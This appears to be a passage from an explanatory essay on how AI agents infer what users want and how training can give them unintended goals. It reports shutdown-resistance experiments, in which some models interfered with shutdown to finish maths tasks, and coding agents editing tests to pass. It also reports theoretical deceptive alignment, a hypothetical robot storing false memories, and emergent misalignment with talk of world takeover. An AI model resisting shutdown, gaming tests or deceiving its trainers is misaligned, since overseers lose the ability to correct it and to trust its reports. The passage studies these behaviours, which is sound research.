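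A harder bug can reverse the second agent's choice. If a repair had only a 4 per cent chance of success, editing the tests would have the higher expected value, 0.05 against 0.04. That result is wrong because the calculation counts a disguised bug as no worse than an honest failure. If editing the tests of someone who wanted working code has a value of −0.5, the expected value of editing is 0.05 − 0.475 = −0.425, and the agent should attempt the repair and report any failure. An agent's interpretation of a request thus has to include how bad different failures would be, which few people spell out when they ask for something.

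The agent can use the same arithmetic to decide when to ask the programmer. If it learns the programmer's goal before acting, its expected value is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.62. That is only 0.02 more than if it repairs the code without asking, so asking isn't worthwhile if it annoys the programmer even slightly. If the agent were only 60 per cent sure that the programmer wanted working code, asking would raise the expected value from 0.6 to 0.76.

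In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this reasoning to switching a machine off. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 1 to its user and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −2. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.4. If it lets the user decide, and the user stops only the bad action, the expected value is 0.8. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, because a user who reaches for it probably knows something the machine doesn't. This reason disappears if the machine is certain that the action is good, or if the user makes mistakes often enough. With a user who makes the wrong decision 40 per cent of the time, deferring is worth only 0.32.

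The model has other weaknesses. If the agent's list of possible goals omits the programmer's real goal, the agent gives that goal zero probability, and no evidence can raise it. For example, the programmer may want a repair that keeps the current file names because other teams rely on them. An agent that considers only "working code" and "passing tests" can become very sure of one and still rename the files. People also often have no settled goal until they see a result they dislike.

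The term P(request | goal) is also a problem, because it requires a theory of how people speak and make mistakes. A tired programmer who types "just get the tests to pass" may be giving permission or venting. Stuart Armstrong has worked on a method by which an AI would do most of the work of inferring a person's preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that people would still have to supply the right assumptions and definitions, as well as the method of learning.

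The model also assumes an answer to Bensinger's question, since it describes a machine that already pursues whatever its user values. Nobody programs this calculation into a language model, though training may produce behaviour that resembles it. We have to find out by experiment whether it does.

### Asking and assuming

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask and wait, or ask while it carries on working. It can also make an assumption, either telling the user or staying silent. *AgentHabit* (2026) sorts agents' responses in roughly this way and adds a category for agents that leave out part of the job without explanation. Telling the user about an assumption lets them correct the agent's goal, whereas they can discover a silent assumption only from the result, if at all.

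Agents have difficulty even noticing that a request leaves something out. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed information from a standard set of real programming problems and tested whether agents noticed the omission, asked about it, and used the answer. The models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. In a study of agents that write research reports, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) therefore separates agents that state an assumption from agents that show no sign of noticing any ambiguity. Only the first kind can be said to have weighed one reading against another.

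The newest models still rarely ask users to clarify their requests. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. The users often left out requirements, mainly in tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, and no other model asked in more than 5 per cent. Across all the models, only 24 per cent of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Another 53 per cent were about something the user had already said, and the rest weren't about a requirement.

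*iPrefBench* (2026) separates gaps in a request that an agent could fill itself from those that only the user could fill. Its agents work on mobile phones and can consult a record of the user's past behaviour. If you always order the same lunch, the agent shouldn't need to ask about it, but it would need to ask whom you are meeting tonight. The best agent asked for only 44.3 per cent of the information that only the user had. Between 60 and 77 per cent of the agents' questions were necessary.

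A low rate of asking isn't a fault in itself. In the invented example, an agent that was 95 per cent sure had almost nothing to gain from a question. But *EgoUseBench* (2026) suggests that agents often stay silent without good reason to be confident. Its agents received images from a user's point of view and had to choose the right item on a website. Four models attempted 28 tasks with ambiguous requests, and 78 of the 112 runs ended with the right item. The researchers read through those 78 to check whether the agent had enough information to identify the item before selecting it. The ambiguity was still unresolved in 20 of 23 successes for a model called Terra, 18 of 21 for Gemini and 17 of 20 for Doubao.

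Those agents reached the right result without knowing it was right. The researchers reviewed only successes, so these figures don't measure how often guessing works, but they show that a benchmark checking only the final result will count lucky guesses as understanding. *EA-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in office work. It tested models on 232 variants of work tasks in which the user's information was incomplete, distracting or contradictory. Several models got apparently correct results by guessing details specific to the user without confirming them.

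Asking the user for missing information doesn't always help. When agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked about a missing requirement on an information task, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases (30 per cent). They met the same requirements 61 per cent of the time when they received the task in its original wording. This was partly because 78 per cent of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task and 9 per cent contradicted it. Real users can also fail to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 programming tasks with missing information, considers separately whether the user could answer a question and whether the answer would be useful.

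Agents respond to instructions about how much to consult the user. On tasks that required action, agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked questions in 78 per cent of cases where the user wanted to review things first, mostly to get confirmation, and in 16 per cent of cases where the user told them to act. Some benchmarks include this kind of instruction. *ClarEval* (2026) tells coding agents to ask when a task is unclear, and *SWE-Clar* (2026) has them question a simulated client before writing software. Such tests measure how well an agent asks when told to, so they don't show whether it would have asked without the instruction.

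In most of these experiments, the agents guess at details of what the user wants, such as which item to buy. The results give little sign that the agents pursue aims of their own. The stakes are higher when an agent has to guess how much the task matters compared with something else the user cares about, such as being able to stop the agent.

### Told to finish and told to stop

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from AI agents, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. Palisade's *Help keep AI under human control* says that this happened more than the researchers had expected, and current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks.

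Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, suspected a simpler explanation. The user had told the model to finish the problems, and it couldn't do that if it shut down, so it had to guess which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team ran a similar experiment on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives Palisade's rates for the three most capable of the 13 models Palisade tested.

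| What the instructions told the model about shutdown | Palisade's experiment: runs in which the model resisted | Google DeepMind's experiment: runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 88 to 95% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 93% |
| Comply with it | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% | 16% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | Grok 4 67% | not tested |
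| It takes priority over all other instructions | Grok 4 2% | 0% |

We can compare the rows in this table but not the two columns of results. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model managed to keep going. Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem, including harmless actions such as trying to submit the answers early, so its 93 per cent is not a rate of sabotage.

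Both columns show that a sentence or two can greatly change the behaviour. Google DeepMind also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted. In every run where Gemini was told to comply but didn't, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

Two further tests are evidence against a desire to survive. In one, the researchers kept the instruction that shutdown took priority, but told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It still complied every time. In the other, they returned to the original instructions but asked Gemini to shut down only after it had submitted its answers, and it always complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results in 500 runs of each test. A system that valued its own survival would have had as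 much reason to resist after finishing the maths as before.

Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment points to accidents caused by unclear instructions rather than to models with their own agenda. But its most successful wording both gave shutdown priority and explained that the model should keep requesting problems. The team added the explanation because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the improvement from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore have come from Gemini knowing how to comply. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the team accepts that resistance could reappear with more runs or in a modified setting.

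Palisade replied that it had never claimed to have found a survival drive. In The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks, so the two teams largely agree about the cause. But Palisade disputes that clear wording fully solves the problem, because Grok 4 still showed some resistance when instructed to prioritise shutdown. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the experiment and found them less effective than the ones it had written. Palisade's side also argues that researchers can find a prompt to remove almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't show how models will behave under the instructions people ordinarily write.

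Ambiguity explains some of the results better than others. When the instructions don't mention shutdown, a model has to guess what its user wants. There is less to guess when the user has told it to comply. As one commenter put it, if you are taking a maths quiz and have been told to let anyone who comes for your pen take it, you don't hide the pen. Grok 4 resisted shutdown in most runs after an instruction of this kind, even when the user added that the task wasn't more important than complying, which is hard to explain entirely as misreading.

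Another commenter argued that the experiment shows exactly the reasoning people fear, in which a model resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it reaching a goal, and that clear instructions only outweigh this reasoning for now. One of the Google DeepMind researchers answered that the results require only a narrow version of this reasoning, in which this particular shutdown would prevent this particular task, and that nothing in them points to a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter saw no real difference, because a model that applied the narrow reasoning to more and longer tasks would resist in more situations. The test with the finished task supports the researcher's view of these models, since their reason to resist ended with the task. It is less reassuring about an agent whose task has no natural end, such as keeping a website online.

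Thorstad cautions against drawing conclusions about catastrophe from this evidence. Palisade studied a single harmless task, and most of the resistance to shutdown that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the 13 models. He suggests that the results for the other 12 might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading of the runs in which models were told to comply with shutdown. But o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs when nobody had mentioned shutdown in advance, and people who give an agent a job don't usually think to mention it.

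Another experiment could help show whether a model that resists shutdown has misread the user's request or is disregarding it. Researchers could show a second copy of the model the full record of a run, up to the shutdown message, and ask what the user would want next. If the second copy answered that the user wanted the maths finished, better instructions would fix the problem. If it answered that the user wanted the shutdown, while the first copy kept resisting, the model would have understood the request and acted on something else.

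## How does training for useful tasks produce goals that nobody specified?

If a model understands what its user wants but does something else, its other aim probably came from training. Training rewards results, and very different systems can produce the same results. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever the tests pass. As long as the tests are correct, an agent that aims to write working programs and one that aims only to pass tests will earn the same score. So will an agent that has no overall aim but many good habits, such as checking first what happens with empty input. Because the score doesn't distinguish these agents, which one the developers get depends on other factors, including what is easiest for the network to learn.

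### A memory that plans ahead

A system can end up with long-term goals even when its developers try to build one without them. Paul Christiano's example in Arbital's *Optimization and goals* is a robot controller designed to choose each action because people would approve of it, whatever happens afterwards.

The controller has two parts, which could both be neural networks. A function S updates the robot's memory s when a new observation x arrives, and a function A picks an action a from the memory:

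aₜ = A(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = S(sₜ, xₜ).

People state how much they would approve of each possible action a at each step t, written rₜ(a). Using recordings of what earlier versions of the robot observed, training adjusts A and S to maximize the total approval, Σ rₜ(aₜ).

A takes a memory and returns the action that people would approve of most at that moment, much as an image classifier returns a label, so it can't plan. The goal comes from S. The robot can't remember everything, so S has to select what to keep, and most facts are worth keeping only because they will help with later actions. If developers trained S only for approval of the next action, it would discard whatever wasn't immediately useful, so they train it for its effect on all later approval. A sufficiently capable S would predict what is going to happen and store whatever leads to the most total approval.

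This is harmless during training, because the recordings are fixed and what S stores can't change the next observation. But once the robot is running, its memory affects its actions, which affect what it observes later. Suppose the robot will need a certain fact ten times and is likely to forget it. S could store a false memory that the user asked for the fact in writing. A would then write it down, because people approve of doing what the user asked. If the robot loses 2 points of approval for the unrequested writing and gains 1 point each time it knows the fact, it gains 8 points overall. In Christiano's extreme version, which he calls facetious, S stores a false memory that the user asked for a second AI whose goal is to maximise the robot's future reward.

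The developers wanted short-term approval, but they also needed a useful memory, and what is useful depends on the future. This is a convincing account of how a goal could get in, but it is less clear that a real system would go as far as inventing memories. Training on the recordings never rewarded S for changing the world, so S would have to extend its calculations to a kind of situation it had not met in training. An S made of simple rules about what to remember wouldn't do that. Christiano accepts that a weak S would have no goals, and says it is unclear whether goals would appear before or after the system reached human-level performance.

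He also considers some remedies. Developers could train S only for the next step and hope that its rules happen to work over longer periods, which he finds optimistic. People could instead approve or disapprove of each change to the memory, but then they would have to work out how the system should store its knowledge.

### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

The way developers train a system can defeat their plans for it even in much simpler cases. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by learning what its users like, or by changing who its users are and what they like so that they become easy to predict. The incentive to change its users is always there, but many learning methods don't act on it. Krueger and colleagues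 call such an incentive hidden, and they tested what makes learning methods start acting on it.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the current step's reward by 0.5 and reduces the next step's by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set their learners to count only the current reward, so the learners should have defected, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

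The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best-scoring fifth periodically replace the worst-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although nobody had changed the rewards. A learner that cooperated at the previous step starts the current one with an advantage, so cooperators tend to get copied.

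Cooperation also arose without copying. In three of five runs, a learner that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. This learner mostly repeats its last choice, so when it cooperates it has usually just cooperated, and the reward is 0. When it defects it has usually just defected, and the reward is −0.5. It can therefore value cooperating about as highly as defecting, even if it ignores the future.

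Krueger and colleagues' remedy for this game was to move the learners among several copies of it, so that each one's cooperation benefited the next learner to arrive. Cooperation then mostly fell to nearly the level of ordinary training. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made the users and their interests change faster. The researchers had built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, so it shows only that a training method can speed up such changes. But the results support Bengio and colleagues' rule against choosing between saved predictors by their published forecasts.

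The cooperating learners may not have had a goal. In the main version of the game, each learner is a single number that sets how likely it is to defect, so it can't represent the next step, let alone plan for it. Population-based training favoured later rewards, but it produced a fixed tendency to cooperate.

### Search inside the trained system

A larger network could do its own planning. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, separate what training selected a system to do from what the system itself pursues, if it pursues anything. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser by this definition. If training produces a network that is one too, they call the network a mesa-optimiser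 and its objective the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

The mesa-objective is whatever goal produced good results on the training cases, and no programmer writes it. Suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent might walk skilfully to a red chair.

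Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when training would favour internal search over ready-made rules. Training has P units of selection to spend, and each unit halves the number of candidates that remain. Building a system that can do x units of search for itself costs f(x) units. Whatever is left pays for ready-made rules, and has to cover N situations that each need different ones. Each situation then receives

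(P − f(x)) / N + x

units in total. Suppose that P is 1,000 and that each unit of search ability costs 50. With 10 situations, spending everything on rules gives each situation 100 units, while spending everything on search gives it only 20. With 100 situations, the rules are down to 10 units each, and search still supplies 20. Rules have to be prepared for every situation in advance, but a system that searches can apply all its effort to the one it is in.

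If this is right, training on very varied work makes internal search more likely, and general-purpose agents need to do very varied work. Other pressures make search less likely. Search takes time whenever the system runs, so a penalty on running time favours rules. Ordinary training may also be unable to reach a search procedure that is useful only once most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

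"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) presents deceptive alignment as the most worrying case. A capable mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective might work out what its developers are rewarding and do it during training because this serves its own objective. It would score as well as a system with the right objective, so more training on similar cases would not correct it. This was a purely theoretical possibility in 2019, and according to the paper, no system at the time produced dangerous mesa-optimisers.

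### The coin at the end of the level

A system can pursue the wrong goal whether or not it searches internally. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new situation earns little reward because it competently pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. This differs from ordinary failure, in which the system stops doing anything sensible. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

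Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

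The rate at which such an agent collects the coin is a poor measure of whether it is trying to collect it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The coin is often on the agent's route, so an agent can collect it without aiming for it. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and when it missed the coin, it kept moving right.

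When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. This is encouraging because a few unusual cases can rule out a wrong goal, but the researchers already knew which wrong goal to rule out. Somebody training a coding agent would have to identify and vary every feature that happens to accompany success.

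It is also hard to say what the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue. To test whether it was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin. The agent kept moving right even when there was nothing left to reach, so it seems to have learned to move in a direction more than to reach a particular place, which makes "goal" a generous description.

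Another experiment gives a clearer case of a goal. An agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Keys had been useful only for opening chests, but the agent kept collecting them when extra keys no longer helped it do that.

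Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for whether a failing system is still pursuing something. For a path τ through an environment, they calculate how probable it would be if the system were pursuing one of a range of goals, and how probable it would be if the system were following one of a range of fixed policies with no goal. They call these probabilities p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ). A system has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

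p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In a test on a small grid, a system that reliably walked to where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of only 0.0674. Calculating these probabilities requires a list of possible goals with a starting probability for each, and it quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

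### When the wrong behaviour scores well

The CoinRun agent scored badly as soon as the coin moved, so anyone still measuring its reward would have noticed. In reward hacking, the system scores well while doing the wrong thing, like the coding agent that rewrites its tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the closely related terms for this problem, but the two call for different responses. More varied training can expose a misgeneralised goal, whereas a faulty reward will keep reinforcing the cheating however varied the tasks are.

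Developers can try to correct the reward or limit how training changes the model in response to it. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, took the second approach. They compared how reinforcement learning changed a model's weights in runs with and without reward hacking, and found that the main directions of change shifted much more in the runs with hacking. They then restricted changes to the directions seen in runs without hacking. In experiments on mathematical problems, this delayed the use of shortcuts but did not prevent it, and better preserved performance on the intended task. The method also needs a run without hacking for comparison.

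Cheating on a task is much more serious if learning to do it changes how a model behaves in other situations, and some experiments suggest that narrow training can have effects of this kind. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), describes several. In one, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

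Training a model on examples of insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. Researchers prevented this by keeping the same examples but changing the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The outputs in the training data were essentially the same in both cases, so the outputs alone can't explain what the model learned.

The insecure-code experiments show that narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly, but the researchers supplied the bad code themselves. A model that discovers a cheat during reinforcement learning has instead tried many things and been rewarded for the one that worked, usually alongside extensive training to be honest and helpful. The experiments are a reason to look for similar effects in such models, but they can't show how often or how strongly those effects occur there.

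### Goals, habits or characters

Researchers disagree about what training changes when it has effects like these. One possibility is that it gives the model a goal, such as getting the tests to pass or obtaining reward. Another, the habit account, is that reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it, making that processing more likely in similar situations. If an agent reads an error message, fixes the fault and earns a reward, training strengthens the reading and the fixing. This can happen without the agent ever thinking about reward.

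The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a dispute over when AI systems optimize for reward. It reports that Alex Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, argued that reward becomes a system's target only under premises too narrow to apply to increasingly powerful AI. Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The person asking wanted proofs, or failing that experiments, showing when reward is the target and when it is not.

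Turner's side is right that rewarding a system doesn't make reward its goal by definition. The CoinRun agent earned all its reward in training from coins and later ran past them. However, the habit account doesn't rule out goals, because reward might strengthen a process of searching for plans, as Hubinger and colleagues suppose, and that search needs a target. Language models are also trained on text about rewards and tests before they receive any reward. If a model's reasoning about how to satisfy the tests leads to a high score, training can strengthen that reasoning too.

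Marks and colleagues propose that training mainly selects a character. In learning to predict text, a model has to learn what all sorts of people, fictional characters and machines would say next. Later training settles which of them the model portrays when it acts as an assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, the researchers ask what sort of character would respond that way. Somebody who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the model more likely to portray somebody like that. If the user asked for the flaws, the same code is evidence only of a character who follows instructions.

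These accounts make different predictions about a coding agent that has earned rewards by editing its tests.

| New situation | Training gave it the goal of passing tests | Training strengthened habits | Training selected a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can edit the tests | It looks for some other way to get a pass | It falls back on ordinary programming | A dishonest character may claim a success it didn't have |
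| A user asks for medical advice | No change, since there are no tests to pass | No change, since little resembles the training | The advice may be careless or harmful |
| In training, the prompts had permitted editing the tests | The same goal, since the same behaviour earned reward | It edits tests mainly when a prompt permits it | It is no more dishonest than before |

Emergent misalignment fits the last column best. It is hard to see why a habit of writing insecure code, or a goal of producing it, would make a model talk about taking over the world. Inoculation prompting is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a habit formed in response to explicit requests might also not appear without them. A defender of the habit account could also say that the habits are broad and that a character is a bundle of them. That may be true, but then the account gives few predictions until somebody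 specifies which habits belong together.

Cases where training never rewarded the behaviour also support the character account. Researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. Tice and colleagues found that the final assistant behaved worse when they added descriptions of badly behaved AI to the text a model first learns from, and better when they added descriptions of well-behaved AI. This suggests that some of a system's goals may come from stories about machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about concealing a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Its later training probably never rewarded an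 interest in paperclips.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much their account explains, and one of their results complicates it, because the assistant's preferences affected text that the model was writing as the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message to continue, in which a user was about to toss a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem of a kind the model prefers, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the model that developers had turned into Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about half the probability.

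A goal could also belong to whatever chooses which character a model plays. If developers reward a model for keeping users in conversation, for example, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems to be losing interest. The model as a whole would then act to keep users talking, even if none of its characters cared about doing so. Unlike the goal of the website-monitoring system, this one would lie inside a single network, so engineers couldn't remove it by rewriting a line of code.

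The character account depends on later training adding little to what a model learned from text. Programs that learned chess and Go entirely by playing for reward became superhuman without any human characters to imitate, so reward alone can build goal-directed behaviour. The evidence on language models is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in later training, which suggests that this training mostly draws out existing abilities, but Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to acquire new abilities when trained on hard chess puzzles. Marks and colleagues expect much more reward training to create more room for goals that belong to no character. Developers increased this training substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account predicting behaviour any less well, but that was an impression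 from working with the models, not a measurement.

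## Can a system's goal be inferred from how it responds to inputs?

Different goals can earn the same reward in training. To find out which one a system pursues, an observer has to put it in a situation where those goals call for different actions and check whether its behaviour changes as a candidate goal requires. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin in CoinRun and found that their agent mostly ignored it.

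An observer can also test a proposed goal by changing things that shouldn't matter to it. If a coding agent is trying to produce working programs, it should respond to a new bug, but renaming the test file shouldn't change what it does. Systems make mistakes, so the observer needs a way to measure how well a goal fits behaviour that is only partly right.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score based on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if assuming it has one helps to predict what it does. The score compares predictions that assume the system pursues a particular goal with random guesses about its actions.

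The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese lies at the left or right end with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which end. We give the mouse a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time.

A mouse that sometimes errs may still be after the cheese, so the score has to allow for every level of competence. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single choice, these "softly optimal" policies take action d in situation s with probability

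π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β sets the level of competence. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the policy picks the best action more and more reliably. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system actually does.

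For our mouse, the best β is about 1.1, which predicts that it takes the cheese path 90 per cent of the time. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.693 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). This equals ln 2 minus the entropy of the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A mouse that chose at random would score 0, and one that always took the cheese path would score 0.69.

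The score measures the evidence for a goal. If the mouse takes the cheese path in 18 of 20 trials, that record is about 1,570 times as probable for a mouse that takes that path 90 per cent of the time as for one that chooses at random.

We can apply the score to a hypothetical coding agent that chooses between two changes to a program in each task. When the tests are correct, one change makes the program work and passes the tests, and the other does neither. When the tests are faulty, one change makes the program work but fails the tests, and the other passes the tests but leaves the program broken. The agent always picks the change that passes the tests.

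| Share of tasks with faulty tests | Score for "make the tests pass" | Score for "make the program work" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The gap between the two scores depends on how many faulty tests we include. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure applies only to the range of situations it was computed on, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different places.

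The last row looks odd because an agent that always leaves the program broken gets the maximum score for the goal of making it work. The measure gives the same score for pursuing a goal and for avoiding it, since both are equally unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

### Choices the observer has to make

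Any behaviour, including the twitching robot's, maximises some utility function, so a careless observer could give every system a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose which outcomes the goal may concern, excluding the system's own actions. They note that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little. But if a system is pursuing something the observer didn't think to include, its score may be misleadingly low.

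An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can search a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to three, the optimal agent's score for the official reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies would succeed and success was weaker evidence of trying. With four squares, the score was 18.9. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its path better.

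This is the kind of result we want from a search for implicit goals, since it gives a better description than the one the designers wrote down. The nearest squares were the quickest way to earn the official reward, so the result doesn't show that the agent cares about those squares in particular. We would need to block the route to them to find out what else the agent would accept.

A related theorem concerns goals that serve other goals. It implies that if a mouse can influence whether it gets the cheese only by choosing which door to go through, the mouse will seem at least as goal-directed towards the doors as towards the cheese. More generally, an agent that steers towards an outcome next week must also steer towards whatever state tomorrow leads to it. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait a week for evidence, but can't tell from the score whether the system values tomorrow's result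 for its own sake or for what comes later.

Computing the score requires running different policies in the system's environment, which is easy on a small grid. MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be impractical in large environments. For an agent with a web browser and a company's files, nobody could list all the outcomes or try all the policies.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a system's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced it, identified exactly which rewards fit, as Amin and Singh explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Let R list the reward for each state. Let P_π hold the probabilities of moving between states when the agent behaves as observed, and P_a the probabilities when it takes action a. With γ as the discount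 on future rewards, the observed behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state if the agent keeps following its policy π. The condition therefore requires that the agent can never gain by switching to another action for one step.

If a mouse always takes the path to cheese instead of an empty corridor, we can infer only that it values cheese at least as much as the empty corridor. Rewards of 10 for cheese and 0 for the corridor fit this behavior, as do rewards of 1 and 0.99. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because a mouse that doesn't care about anything could still always fetch the cheese.

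Amin and Singh argue that part of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in zero point and scale. No experiment can rule out that the system is indifferent between all the states. But an observer who can choose the environments can resolve the remaining ambiguity, and Amin and Singh prove that this takes few experiments.

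Suppose cheese is worth 1 to a mouse, an empty corridor is worth 0, and an apple is worth some unknown amount in between. We offer the mouse a choice between an apple and a tunnel that leads to cheese half the time and to an empty corridor otherwise. If it takes the apple, the apple is worth at least 0.5, and we next offer a tunnel that leads to cheese three-quarters of the time. Each test halves the range, so ten tests determine the apple's value to within about 0.001.

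The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and that its reward function stays the same. Optimal behaviour is a strong assumption. A single mistake permanently sends our search into the wrong half of the range, and a mouse that chooses wrongly one time in ten would complete ten tests without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time. We could repeat each test and use the majority choice, but this works only if the mistakes are random.

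### Many mixtures of reward and irrationality fit too

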